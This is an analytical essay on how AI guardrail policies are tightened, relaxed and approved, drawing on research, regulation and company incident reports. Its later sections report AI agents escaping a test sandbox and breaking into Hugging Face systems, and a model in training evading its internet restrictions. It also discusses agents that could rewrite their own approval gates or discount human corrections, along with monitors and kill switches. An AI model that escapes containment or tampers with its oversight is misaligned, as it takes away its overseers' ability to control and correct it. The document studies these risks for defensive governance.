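Rules that protect against unwanted permissions can still let someone cause unwanted restrictions. *ActGov* (2026) has a language model refine a guardrail's rules from test results. It instructs the model that evidence of attacks may be used to restrict what an agent can do, but information about the attacker may not be used to grant permissions. Rules that deny an action or require approval outrank rules that allow it. Someone who wants more restrictions could try to stage attacks that supply the evidence for them.

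*SafeCoEvo* (2026) uses a guard policy that describes how an agent should interpret the guard's warnings. The instructions allow changes to this policy only when several episodes show the same problem, so a single false positive or false negative is not enough. This should filter out isolated mistakes, but one person with five accounts can still send five matching reports. The requirement also delays the response to a real incident, which may be unacceptable if the first harm was serious.

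An operator can require each incident report to match a logged action that the guardrail allowed, which makes it harder to invent an incident outright. Someone still has to judge whether the action was harmful. To avoid waiting for that judgement, the operator could tighten the policy immediately and cancel the change if nobody confirms the incident within two weeks. But cancelling the change loosens the policy, so if automatic changes can only tighten it, the restriction would stay until a person removed it.

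### When a block causes harm

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) lets restrictive changes take effect at once because refusing an action creates no new security risk, it argues. This is reasonable for a payment that can wait until tomorrow, but wrong when the agent is trying to prevent or limit damage. For example, if an operator responds to the deleted code branch by blocking all deletions and the agent later finds a leaked access key, the agent can't delete the key, which stays usable.

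The problem is more obvious for machines that move. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) notes that pausing a system's learning does not by itself keep a robot or vehicle safe, and calls for a separately verified fallback. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a control layer that can also interrupt and recover from an action in progress. In 1,000 simulated trials, it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during execution, it reduced the share of trials that continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. The other guardrails tested were just as good at blocking actions in advance, but could not detect problems that arose during execution.

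An operator can permit a short list of protective actions from the start, such as revoking a key or stopping a runaway job. Keeping the list intact limits how strict the policy can become, but it doesn't break the tighten-only rule. Adding an action to the list after an incident would loosen the policy.

Restrictions can also build up unevenly between groups. Marín and Chaudhary describe a feedback loop that starts when a system has little data about a group and therefore treats it more strictly. The system then blocks more of the group's actions and records them as further anomalies, which count as grounds for the stricter treatment. Since blocked actions have no outcome, the system may never collect evidence that most of them were harmless.

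In one worked example, an agent screens loan applications, 12% of which come from a minority group. At first it blocks 12% of applications from each group. By the 500th application, it blocks 38% from the minority group and still 12% from the rest. The bias test needs at least 30 minority applications, which takes 250 applications in total, and the difference becomes statistically significant only after about 408. Autopilot acts at application 300 because it monitors the difference directly.

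The remedy they describe increases the bandit's penalty for false blocks relative to missed harms. This would encourage the bandit to block less, although they call it a tightening. If the system could only tighten, it would have to close the gap by blocking more of the majority's applications. Of 1,000 applicants, 880 belong to the majority, and raising their block rate from 12% to 38% would reject about 229 more people without helping anyone in the minority.

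Finally, people who are blocked too often may switch to a tool without a guardrail. Suppose a guardrail misses 20% of harmful actions, and tightening it reduces this to 10%. If 15% of all use then moves to an unguarded tool, the overall miss rate becomes 0.85 × 10% + 15% = 23.5%, which is higher than the original 20%. In this example, tightening no longer lowers the overall miss rate once about 11% of use has moved.

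A similar shift can happen within one product. If Claude Code's guardrail wrongly blocked 20% of harmless actions, an agent would probably reach the limit of three blocks in a row or twenty in a session within 100 actions. The user would then make the decisions, and in Anthropic's experiment, people stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did.

### What false blocks cost in deployed systems

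Companies report rates much lower than 20% for deployed classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a guardrail against jailbreaks, particularly those that seek help with weapons. The first version raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The newer version refused 0.05% of harmless queries in one month of traffic on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was also harder to attack, and testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. It screens every exchange with a probe that takes little compute and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. This improved detection, which reduced both wrongful refusals and missed attacks.

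A more recent paper, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), tested a monitor that flags conversations but does not block them. Claude Fable 5 assessed each of its own conversations and, at a false-positive rate of 1%, flagged 78% of those that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful. If the monitor were used as a guardrail at the same setting, it would wrongly block about twenty times as often as the classifier on Sonnet 4.5, although the two figures come from different models and tests.

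For agents, even a low rate of false blocks adds up because one task may need hundreds of actions. At the 0.4% that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's guardrail, the chance of at least one false block in 200 harmless actions is 55%, if the errors are independent. The rate also depends heavily on the work. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which the same guardrail blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions (19.8%) on tasks such as cleaning up branches and restarting services. The requests were deliberately varied in how specific and risky they were, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use, but an operator whose agents mainly do such work should expect a rate well above 0.4%.

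Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 shows the drawback of starting with a very broad restriction. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent them to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent testing affected by the safeguards.

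Anthropic chose the broad block because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. It also planned to narrow the block later. Without a way to do that, a restriction this broad would have been much harder to justify.

### Ways to relax a policy

Operators can loosen a policy in several ways, which differ mainly in what an attacker can influence and what happens if everyone forgets the restriction.

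| Method | What starts the relaxation | How an attacker could exploit it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The calendar | Wait for the date | The restriction ends |
| Loosening only by people | Someone's request | Deceive that person or steal their access | The restriction stays |
| Trial on sampled cases | Results from the sample | Fill the sample with harmless actions | The restriction stays |
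| Periodic review | The calendar, then a person's decision | Behave well before the review | The restriction stays |

**Expiry dates** would limit the damage from mistaken reports. If each reduction of 0.0495 lapsed after 90 days, the threshold would depend only on incidents in the past 90 days. Four incidents in that period would put it at 0.302, and eleven would still stop everything. After 90 days without an incident, it would return to 0.5. An attacker could not speed up the relaxation by sending harmless traffic, as they can under the two-way online rule. But an attacker who knows the expiry date can wait for it, so expiry is a poor choice for a restriction that protects against catastrophic harm.

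An expired rule must also be removed from wherever the agent or guardrail reads it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tests whether AI agents' memory systems still return revoked policies, and whether the agents then act unsafely. The defences it compares include one that removes revoked entries before the agent reads anything and others that act only after the agent has read them. If a guardrail stores its rules as memory entries, the operator should therefore test whether a rule is still retrieved after its expiry date, as well as checking that the entry is labelled correctly.

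**Letting only people loosen a policy** prevents automatic relaxation, but it shifts the risk to whoever has that power. Marín and Chaudhary criticise systems with override switches because an attacker can steal access to them. But RiskGate also needs an operator who can raise its settings after it tightens too much, so its operators have to protect a similar form of access. People may also be slow to loosen a policy, because whoever approves the change is easy to blame for any harm that is then missed, while the burden of keeping a restriction is spread over many users.

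When people loosen a policy, they should treat the result as a new policy. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* requires a separate certificate for every relaxation. The AAM/5C model applies the same idea to restoring an earlier policy. Each version has a number, and the system rejects permissions issued under versions below a minimum. To restore an old version, the operator publishes its content under a new number. Reactivating the old number would require lowering the minimum, which could bring back permissions the operator had revoked for other reasons.

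Anthropic's biology update is a well-documented example of people loosening a policy. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and outside experts, created new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology queries were sent to the weaker model. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate. Retraining can also make a classifier block queries it previously allowed, so the update is not necessarily a loosening in the strict sense.

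**Trial relaxation** tests a looser policy before it fully replaces the current one. With *Persona Guardrail* (2026), an operator can run a candidate policy alongside the active one and compare their decisions. The candidate must meet set standards for security, usefulness, reliability and speed, and a person reviews every activation. If the candidate fails, the active policy stays in place. This comparison identifies the blocked actions that the new policy would allow, but someone still has to judge whether those actions are harmful.

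In the email example, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 would release 143 emails, three of them harmful. Reviewers who examined a random 30 would have a 49% chance of missing all three. They would do better to review all 143, which is feasible here but not for a system with millions of blocks. An attacker could also submit many harmless emails with scores between 0.3 and 0.5, so that the range looks safer than it is. Sampling a fixed number from each account would make this harder.

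**Periodic review** sets a date for someone to reconsider a restriction, like the June review in the fictional change record. The main difference from expiry is that the restriction stays in force if the date passes unnoticed. A restriction prompted by an unconfirmed incident with limited possible damage is a good candidate for expiry, because forgetting the incident would do little harm. After a confirmed incident with irreversible consequences, it is safer to keep the restriction until a reviewer has examined it.

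### Limits that relax during a task

*RATION* multiplies an activity limit by 1.5 after each intervention, so it relaxes where a tighten-only policy would become stricter. The limits apply to total tool calls, calls that change data or contact a third party, and the amount of text processed. For each type of task, RATION sets them at the 95th percentile of past harmless runs, so about one harmless run in twenty exceeds any given limit, and up to 15% exceed at least one of the three. If the limits were absolute, many of these harmless tasks would fail.

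The limits relax quickly. An agent with an initial limit of 20 calls can make 1,000 after ten interventions. If each intervention added 20 calls, the agent would need 49. The limits are therefore a weak barrier against a persistent agent. But RATION builds a new policy for each task, so an attacker can't use one task to loosen the limits for the next. Explicit constraints from the user's request, such as the permitted recipient of an email, never relax, and neither does the list of permitted tools.

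These fixed rules provide most of the protection. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended agent tasks, they reduced the success rate of attacks from 53.7% to 5.9%. Adding the adjustable limits reduced it to 1.4%, but the share of user tasks completed under attack also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%. On telecom tasks from another benchmark, DTap, the adjustable limits did not change the attack success rate, which stayed at 6.4%, and slightly increased the number of completed tasks. These tests compared only policies with and without the adjustable limits, so they can't show whether 1.5 is a good factor or how the limits would perform if they never relaxed.

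The researchers also used automated methods to improve attacks against RATION specifically, which raised the success rate on the telecom tasks to between 12.0% and 15.7%. Most of the successful attacks exploited altered descriptions of the agent's tools, and restoring the trusted descriptions brought the rate down to 1.2%. The relaxing limits were therefore probably not the main weakness, although an attacker who deliberately triggered one intervention after another might get further.

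## Who approves a change, and when it takes effect

Someone must be accountable for any change that outlasts a single task. An operator can require a person's approval before any change, let changes take effect immediately and review them later, or approve certain changes in advance within declared limits.

### The salary email under three arrangements

In the fictional change record, the agent emailed the salary file to all staff on Friday 6 March, and the rule against it took effect on Monday 9 March at 14:20. Suppose the email went out at 16:20 on Friday and the company noticed immediately. For the next 70 hours, nothing prevented a repeat, because the head of payroll had to approve the rule first. In the replay of 30 days of email, the rule would have stopped two harmful messages. At that rate, the chance of another leak within 70 hours is about 18%.

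If the rule takes effect before the head of payroll reviews it on Monday, the program can close the gap in ten minutes. By Monday, the payroll rule would have blocked about one harmless email. But the program might have written the broad rule instead, which blocks all attachments to inside recipients. The company sends 200 such emails a day, so if traffic is even across the week, the broad rule would have blocked about 580 before anyone reviewed it.

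Under the third arrangement, the company has agreed in advance that the program may add a blocking rule without asking, provided that:

- a solver finds no newly allowed request;
- a replay of the last 30 days finds at most 15 newly blocked emails and 30 newly escalated ones;
- a person reviews the rule within five working days.

The payroll rule would have blocked 11 emails and escalated 26 in the replay, which is within these limits, so it takes effect after 15 minutes of tests. The broad rule would have blocked about 6,000, so a person must approve it first.

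To estimate the workload, suppose the program proposes 40 changes a month and each takes half an hour to review. Under the third arrangement, suppose also that 32 of the changes fall within the limits and that the five-day review covers only a sample of four. All these figures are invented.

| | Approval first | Review later | Approved in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll rule takes effect after | 70 hours | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
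| Chance of another leak before then | 18% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Emails blocked by Monday if the program writes the broad rule | 0 | about 580 | 0 |
| Reviewer hours per month | 20 | 20, plus complaints | 6, plus the work of setting the limits |

The third arrangement looks best here, mainly because its limits happen to separate the good rule from the bad one. The limits count blocked emails, whether or not the blocks are correct, and nine of the payroll rule's 11 blocks were mistakes. Ten rules that each block 14 emails a month would all pass, so the company also needs a limit on their combined effect. A program that could escalate without limit might send every doubtful email to a person and still comply.

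Habitual approval is a risk in all three cases. A reviewer who has accepted 38 sound changes this month may barely read the next one. In Anthropic's experiment with permission requests, testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, although judging a command is a different task from judging a rule. Reviewing a change after it takes effect also creates a bias towards keeping it. If no salary file leaks over the weekend, the new rule seems to have worked, but there was an 82% chance of no leak without it. Approving limits in advance requires fewer decisions, but one careless decision affects every change made under those limits.

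The operator also has to decide what happens if nobody reviews a change. If a change needs approval before it takes effect, the safety gap stays open until someone responds. A restriction that takes effect before review remains in place unless it has an expiry date. An urgent case may justify stopping by default, with a short deadline for objections.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a new policy first applies to a small share of the traffic and reaches the rest only if nothing goes wrong. This works well for catching a rule that is far too broad. If the ban on inside attachments applied to 5% of email on its first day, it would block about ten messages, and people would probably complain by midday. But the payroll rule blocks only 11 emails a month across the whole company. In a 5% stage, the first block would come after about 55 days on average, so a first week without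 problems would not show whether the rule works well.

Staging also suits loosening a policy better than tightening one. Loosening a policy for 5% of traffic first keeps the rest under the old protection, but tightening it that way after an incident leaves 95% of traffic exposed to a known failure. For an urgent tightening, a replay followed by full release is usually better.

The operator should assign whole accounts to the trial group rather than individual emails. Otherwise an attacker can repeat a blocked request until it is handled under the looser policy. With 5% of emails in the trial, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of reaching that policy at least once.

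Qi and colleagues include rollback hooks among an agent's runtime safeguards, along with channels for people to receive alerts, approve actions and take over. Rolling back a guardrail means restoring an earlier policy, which can also undo changes worth keeping. If policy 32 added the payroll rule and policy 33 fixed an unrelated leak, restoring policy 31 removes both. The operator should instead publish a policy 34 that drops the payroll rule and keeps the leak fix.

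If a manager has to approve every loosening, even the removal of a faulty new rule, a rule that mistakenly blocks all of the company's attachments on Friday evening might stay in force until Monday. The operator could instead authorize the engineer on call to restore the previous version during the first day or two after a change. However, an attacker blocked by the new rule could then flood that engineer with complaints to get it removed.

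### Why the agent must not control the gate

All of these arrangements depend on a gate, meaning the tests and approvals that a proposed change must pass before it takes effect. An agent that can alter the gate can approve its own changes.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, develop this point for agents that modify themselves. They propose two gates for each edit. It has to preserve or improve the agent's usefulness, and it has to leave the agent able to learn from later corrections. The second gate is there because an agent that behaves well now may later stop responding to feedback. It could keep running its update procedure while giving human corrections less and less weight.

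To test for this, an operator can apply a fixed batch of corrections after each edit and measure how much the system's behaviour changes. For a guardrail that learns, the operator might supply 20 newly labelled emails, then check similar emails outside the batch. If the guardrail changes its verdict only on the 20, it has memorised those exceptions without learning a general rule.

The paper's experiment on a small artificial classification task illustrates the concern but is weak evidence for it. One learner stopped at a set amount of training and another trained 2.4 times as much. Their accuracy was almost the same, 91.7% and 91.5%. After an identical round of corrections, the first gained 0.50 points on held-out data and the second 0.44. The reported spread in each gain was more than 0.3 points, several times the difference between them. Wang and colleagues present the study as a toy example,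 and it did not test a gate.

Wang and colleagues' argument about who controls the gate is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the experiment. If the agent can rewrite the gate, the gate becomes one more thing for the agent to optimise. Adding a second gate to control changes to the first doesn't solve this, since the agent may be able to edit that one too. They suggest several ways to end the regress, including external approval, hardware constraints, monitors that nobody can alter while the system runs, and a rule that applies the same test to changes in the gate as to any other edit.

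A tamper-evident log reveals that someone changed the gate but doesn't prevent the change. A monitor that nobody can alter is protected from the agent, but the operator can't fix its mistakes either. A gate that applies its test to itself still needs something outside it to enforce the result. In most organisations, the chain of checks will have to end with people who hold credentials the agent can't obtain. These people can be deceived or careless, but the agent then has to get past them instead of just editing a file.

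Preventing the agent from editing the rules is not enough to achieve this. An office agent that can't edit the rule on outside email might still be able to add an address to the list of trusted recipients. It might also write to the incident log from which a program derives new rules, or delete the harmful cases from the replay set. In *AIR*, the agent itself judges whether an incident has occurred and writes the rule that will restrict it later. A separate reviewer could still make that arrangement safe, as long as the agent can only propose a rule and the evidence comes from logs it can't change.

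### Advance approval in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes the third arrangement law for some systems. Before selling a high-risk AI system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. However, a change to a system that continues to learn after release does not count as substantial if the provider determined the change at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

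Suppose a bank uses an agent to assess loan applications, which the Act treats as high-risk, and the system's guardrail adjusts its own threshold. The provider could document that the threshold will move between 0.3 and 0.5, how it moves, and how the provider tests the result. Changes within that range would then need no new assessment. An unplanned move to 0.6 would need one only if it were substantial under the Act's definition, meaning that it affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

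The Act doesn't specify how wide such a range may be. For most of the uses it lists, including credit, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to agree to the range. A provider that documented "any threshold from 0 to 1" would struggle to show that the system stays accurate throughout, but an authority might not object until something had gone wrong.

Three other articles bear on what happens after approval:

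- **Article 12** requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, including events that help to identify a substantial modification. Providers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An auditor who looked into a March decision in October might therefore find nothing.
- **Article 15(4)** requires developers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The feedback loop in Marín and Chaudhary's loan example is of this kind.
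- **Article 73** requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before it investigates an incident in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An automatic rule change is a corrective measure rather than an investigation, so the article probably permits it. But a guardrail that overwrites its old policy within ten minutes could destroy evidence the authorities need, so the provider should save a copy of the old policy first.

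None of this is routine practice yet. The main duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and the later one covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as machinery. Articles 43(4) and 73 depend on the same high-risk classification, so they will have little practical effect on these systems before those dates.

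### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the advance plan. Congress gave it this power in 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to market a device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer may later make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA issued its final guidance for devices with AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

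The guidance asks for three parts, which would translate readily to an email guardrail:

| Part of the plan | What the FDA asks for | Equivalent for the email guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes, whether they are automatic or manual, and whether they apply to all devices or only some | New blocking rules for mass email that use labels from a fixed list |
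| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will manage data, retrain, test against acceptance criteria and release the update | Solver check, replay limits, fresh test cases, rollback |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of the changes together, and how the protocol controls the risks | Expected leaks prevented and harmless emails blocked |

For software that marks suspected strokes on brain scans, the plan might allow retraining for a new model of scanner if the new version detects at least as many strokes on a separate test set and raises no more than a stated number of false alarms. If a retrained version fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A change that the plan doesn't cover may need a new application.

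A change to the plan itself also generally needs FDA review, so the manufacturer can adjust its software within the plan's limits, perhaps automatically, but can't change those limits on its own authority. The drawback is that the manufacturer must predict its changes well enough to specify tests for them, which an operator responding to incidents often can't do. A plan can authorise a kind of response, such as another blocking rule of a known form, but not a response to a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

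### Guardrails outside these rules

Most of the guardrails described so far would fall outside both regimes. An agent that sends ordinary office email or edits code is not a medical device and does not normally count as high-risk in the EU. Even in a hospital, the FDA's rules may not apply to a guardrail such as ClinGuard, because US law excludes software for administrative support of a health-care facility from its definition of a device. The EU Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

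Separate rules cover the developers of the most capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices correspond to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially modifies its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer doesn't need anyone's approval, and the duty concerns the general framework, so it could change a guardrail's threshold every day without publishing anything.

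### OpenAI restricts first

OpenAI's response to an incident in July 2026 is the best-documented recent case of restricting first and reviewing afterwards. During an internal security evaluation, its agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the measures that followed concern where models may run and what they can access, which goes well beyond a guardrail's rules, but they raise the same questions about who may tighten or relax restrictions and how fast.

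According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company immediately paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each workload separately to decide whether it could resume. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first.

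A test result led to a second restriction. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its own safety framework. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, although Astra had played no part in the July incident. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run and many workloads that had not met the new standard were still on hold.

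OpenAI acknowledged that this was very expensive and delayed its research, and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It first moved safety research, which a blanket pause would also have delayed, to the new environments.

The August rules also included a default for undecided cases. If a monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

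In September, an incident tested this rule. A model in training exploited a configuration error to get past its internet restrictions and put questions to an outside chatbot. Infobae's *OpenAI creó un sistema para frenar a sus modelos de IA* (2026) gives the times from OpenAI's account:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:50 | First reply from the outside chatbot |
| 10:02 | Monitor raises an alert of the highest priority |
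| 10:05 | A person confirms the alert |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run by hand |

Under the 30-minute rule, the run should have stopped by about 10:32, but it continued for another two hours. Detection and the alert to a person both worked, but the automatic stop failed. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff were confused about whether the run should have stopped. A written rule about who pauses what was not enough when people expected software to do it for them.

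OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In November it presented Control Room, a central system that can stop research work. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue before it produces any output. After a person or a monitor orders a stop, the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds. The job's own program may keep running, but it can't make progress without the model. If Control Room fails, the most advanced research models stop too.

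This is the kind of gate Wang and colleagues call for, because it doesn't rely on the governed process to obey. The gate would have closed most of the gap in September if the monitor had sent the order at 10:02. It could not have recovered the 12 minutes before the alert, and the 35 seconds don't include the time a person takes to decide. The regress also continues, because OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, and will increasingly depend on monitors whose own reliability someone has to check.

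### From pauses to prior approval

After these emergency restrictions, OpenAI moved towards approval in advance. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement-learning run continues. A safety case is an evidence-based argument, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called matching the standard of those industries an aspiration. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this type of training, not deployment. The guidelines also recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can overwrite them and pausing an affected run automatically after a priority alert.

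CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that research jobs in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's account of 18 November, describes a three-stage release. A model starts in isolated research environments, then goes to employees for practical work, and finally to outside users. It needs a safety review before each move. The company has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the standards.

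OpenAI approves changes to its safeguards internally. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The November account says only that the group "may" review the company's judgements at each stage, so it is unclear which decisions the group actually reviews. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the group that recommends safeguards also settles disagreements about whether to disclose an incident to the public.

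### What outsiders could verify

Nearly everything known about these changes comes from OpenAI. The company replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach. The test is useful, but OpenAI built the monitoring after studying the same incident. The September alert is better evidence of detection because the failure was new. CIOL points out that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room, no count of the jobs it has stopped and no figures on false alarms.

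The public record may also have been incomplete. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging among other things that it had misled the public about safety. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed or outside researchers had found. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations, and the reports don't give the severity of most of the cases. If the figure is right, anyone who judged the August restrictions by the published incidents saw only a small part of the evidence.

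The state obtained this figure through legal powers that researchers and customers don't have. They may learn more from four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which signed agreements with OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what these organisations may receive, depending on the assessment, including source code, training data, unfinished versions of models, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo will see records of interventions in training, which should let it check whether particular alerts led to a pause.

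In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Apollo's account of the terms, which limit what the public will learn. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. In the post, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

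Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for such arrangements. The first is the best current practice. At the second, which they recommend as the next goal for leading developers, auditors have more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation more broadly. Only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible, could auditors rule out significant deception. They also recommend a review after each serious incident. The four agreements partly meet the second level, but OpenAI signed them four months after July, after the pauses had ended. Anyone judging who relaxed which restriction, and on what evidence, will have to rely on the records.

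### Anthropic's published loosening

Outsiders had an easier task with a change Anthropic made in February 2026 to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. As *Semafor* reported that month, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

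The revision clearly loosened the policy on that point, since it permits development that the earlier text ruled out. The overall change is harder to classify because version 3.0 also introduced regular risk reports and a published roadmap for safety work, so a reader who counted new obligations might have called it stricter. Anthropic publishes its policy in numbered versions, so anyone could compare the two texts, see that the pledge had been removed, and object. Version 2 had also committed the company to updating the public text before a change took effect and to recording the differences in a change log.

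Publication gave outsiders no say in the decision. METR's 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists commitments to halt development and procedures for updating the policy among the features that such policies share. A company can use the update procedures to remove its commitment to halt. Under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, the board of directors had to approve revisions after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in the company. No model or engineering team could approve a revision, but the decision remained inside the company that would bear the cost of a pause.

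OpenAI's restrictions after July have no comparable record. The company also publishes its *Preparedness Framework* in versions, but it announced the 30-minute rule, the monitoring requirements and the conditions for resuming work in a series of posts. In August it said it would later revise the framework to include the new safeguards. OpenAI could extend the 30 minutes to two hours next spring without having to change any numbered document. A published version also shows only what a company has promised. Readers could see that Anthropic had removed the pledge, but they couldn't tell from the text whether the company had ever been close to having to keep it.
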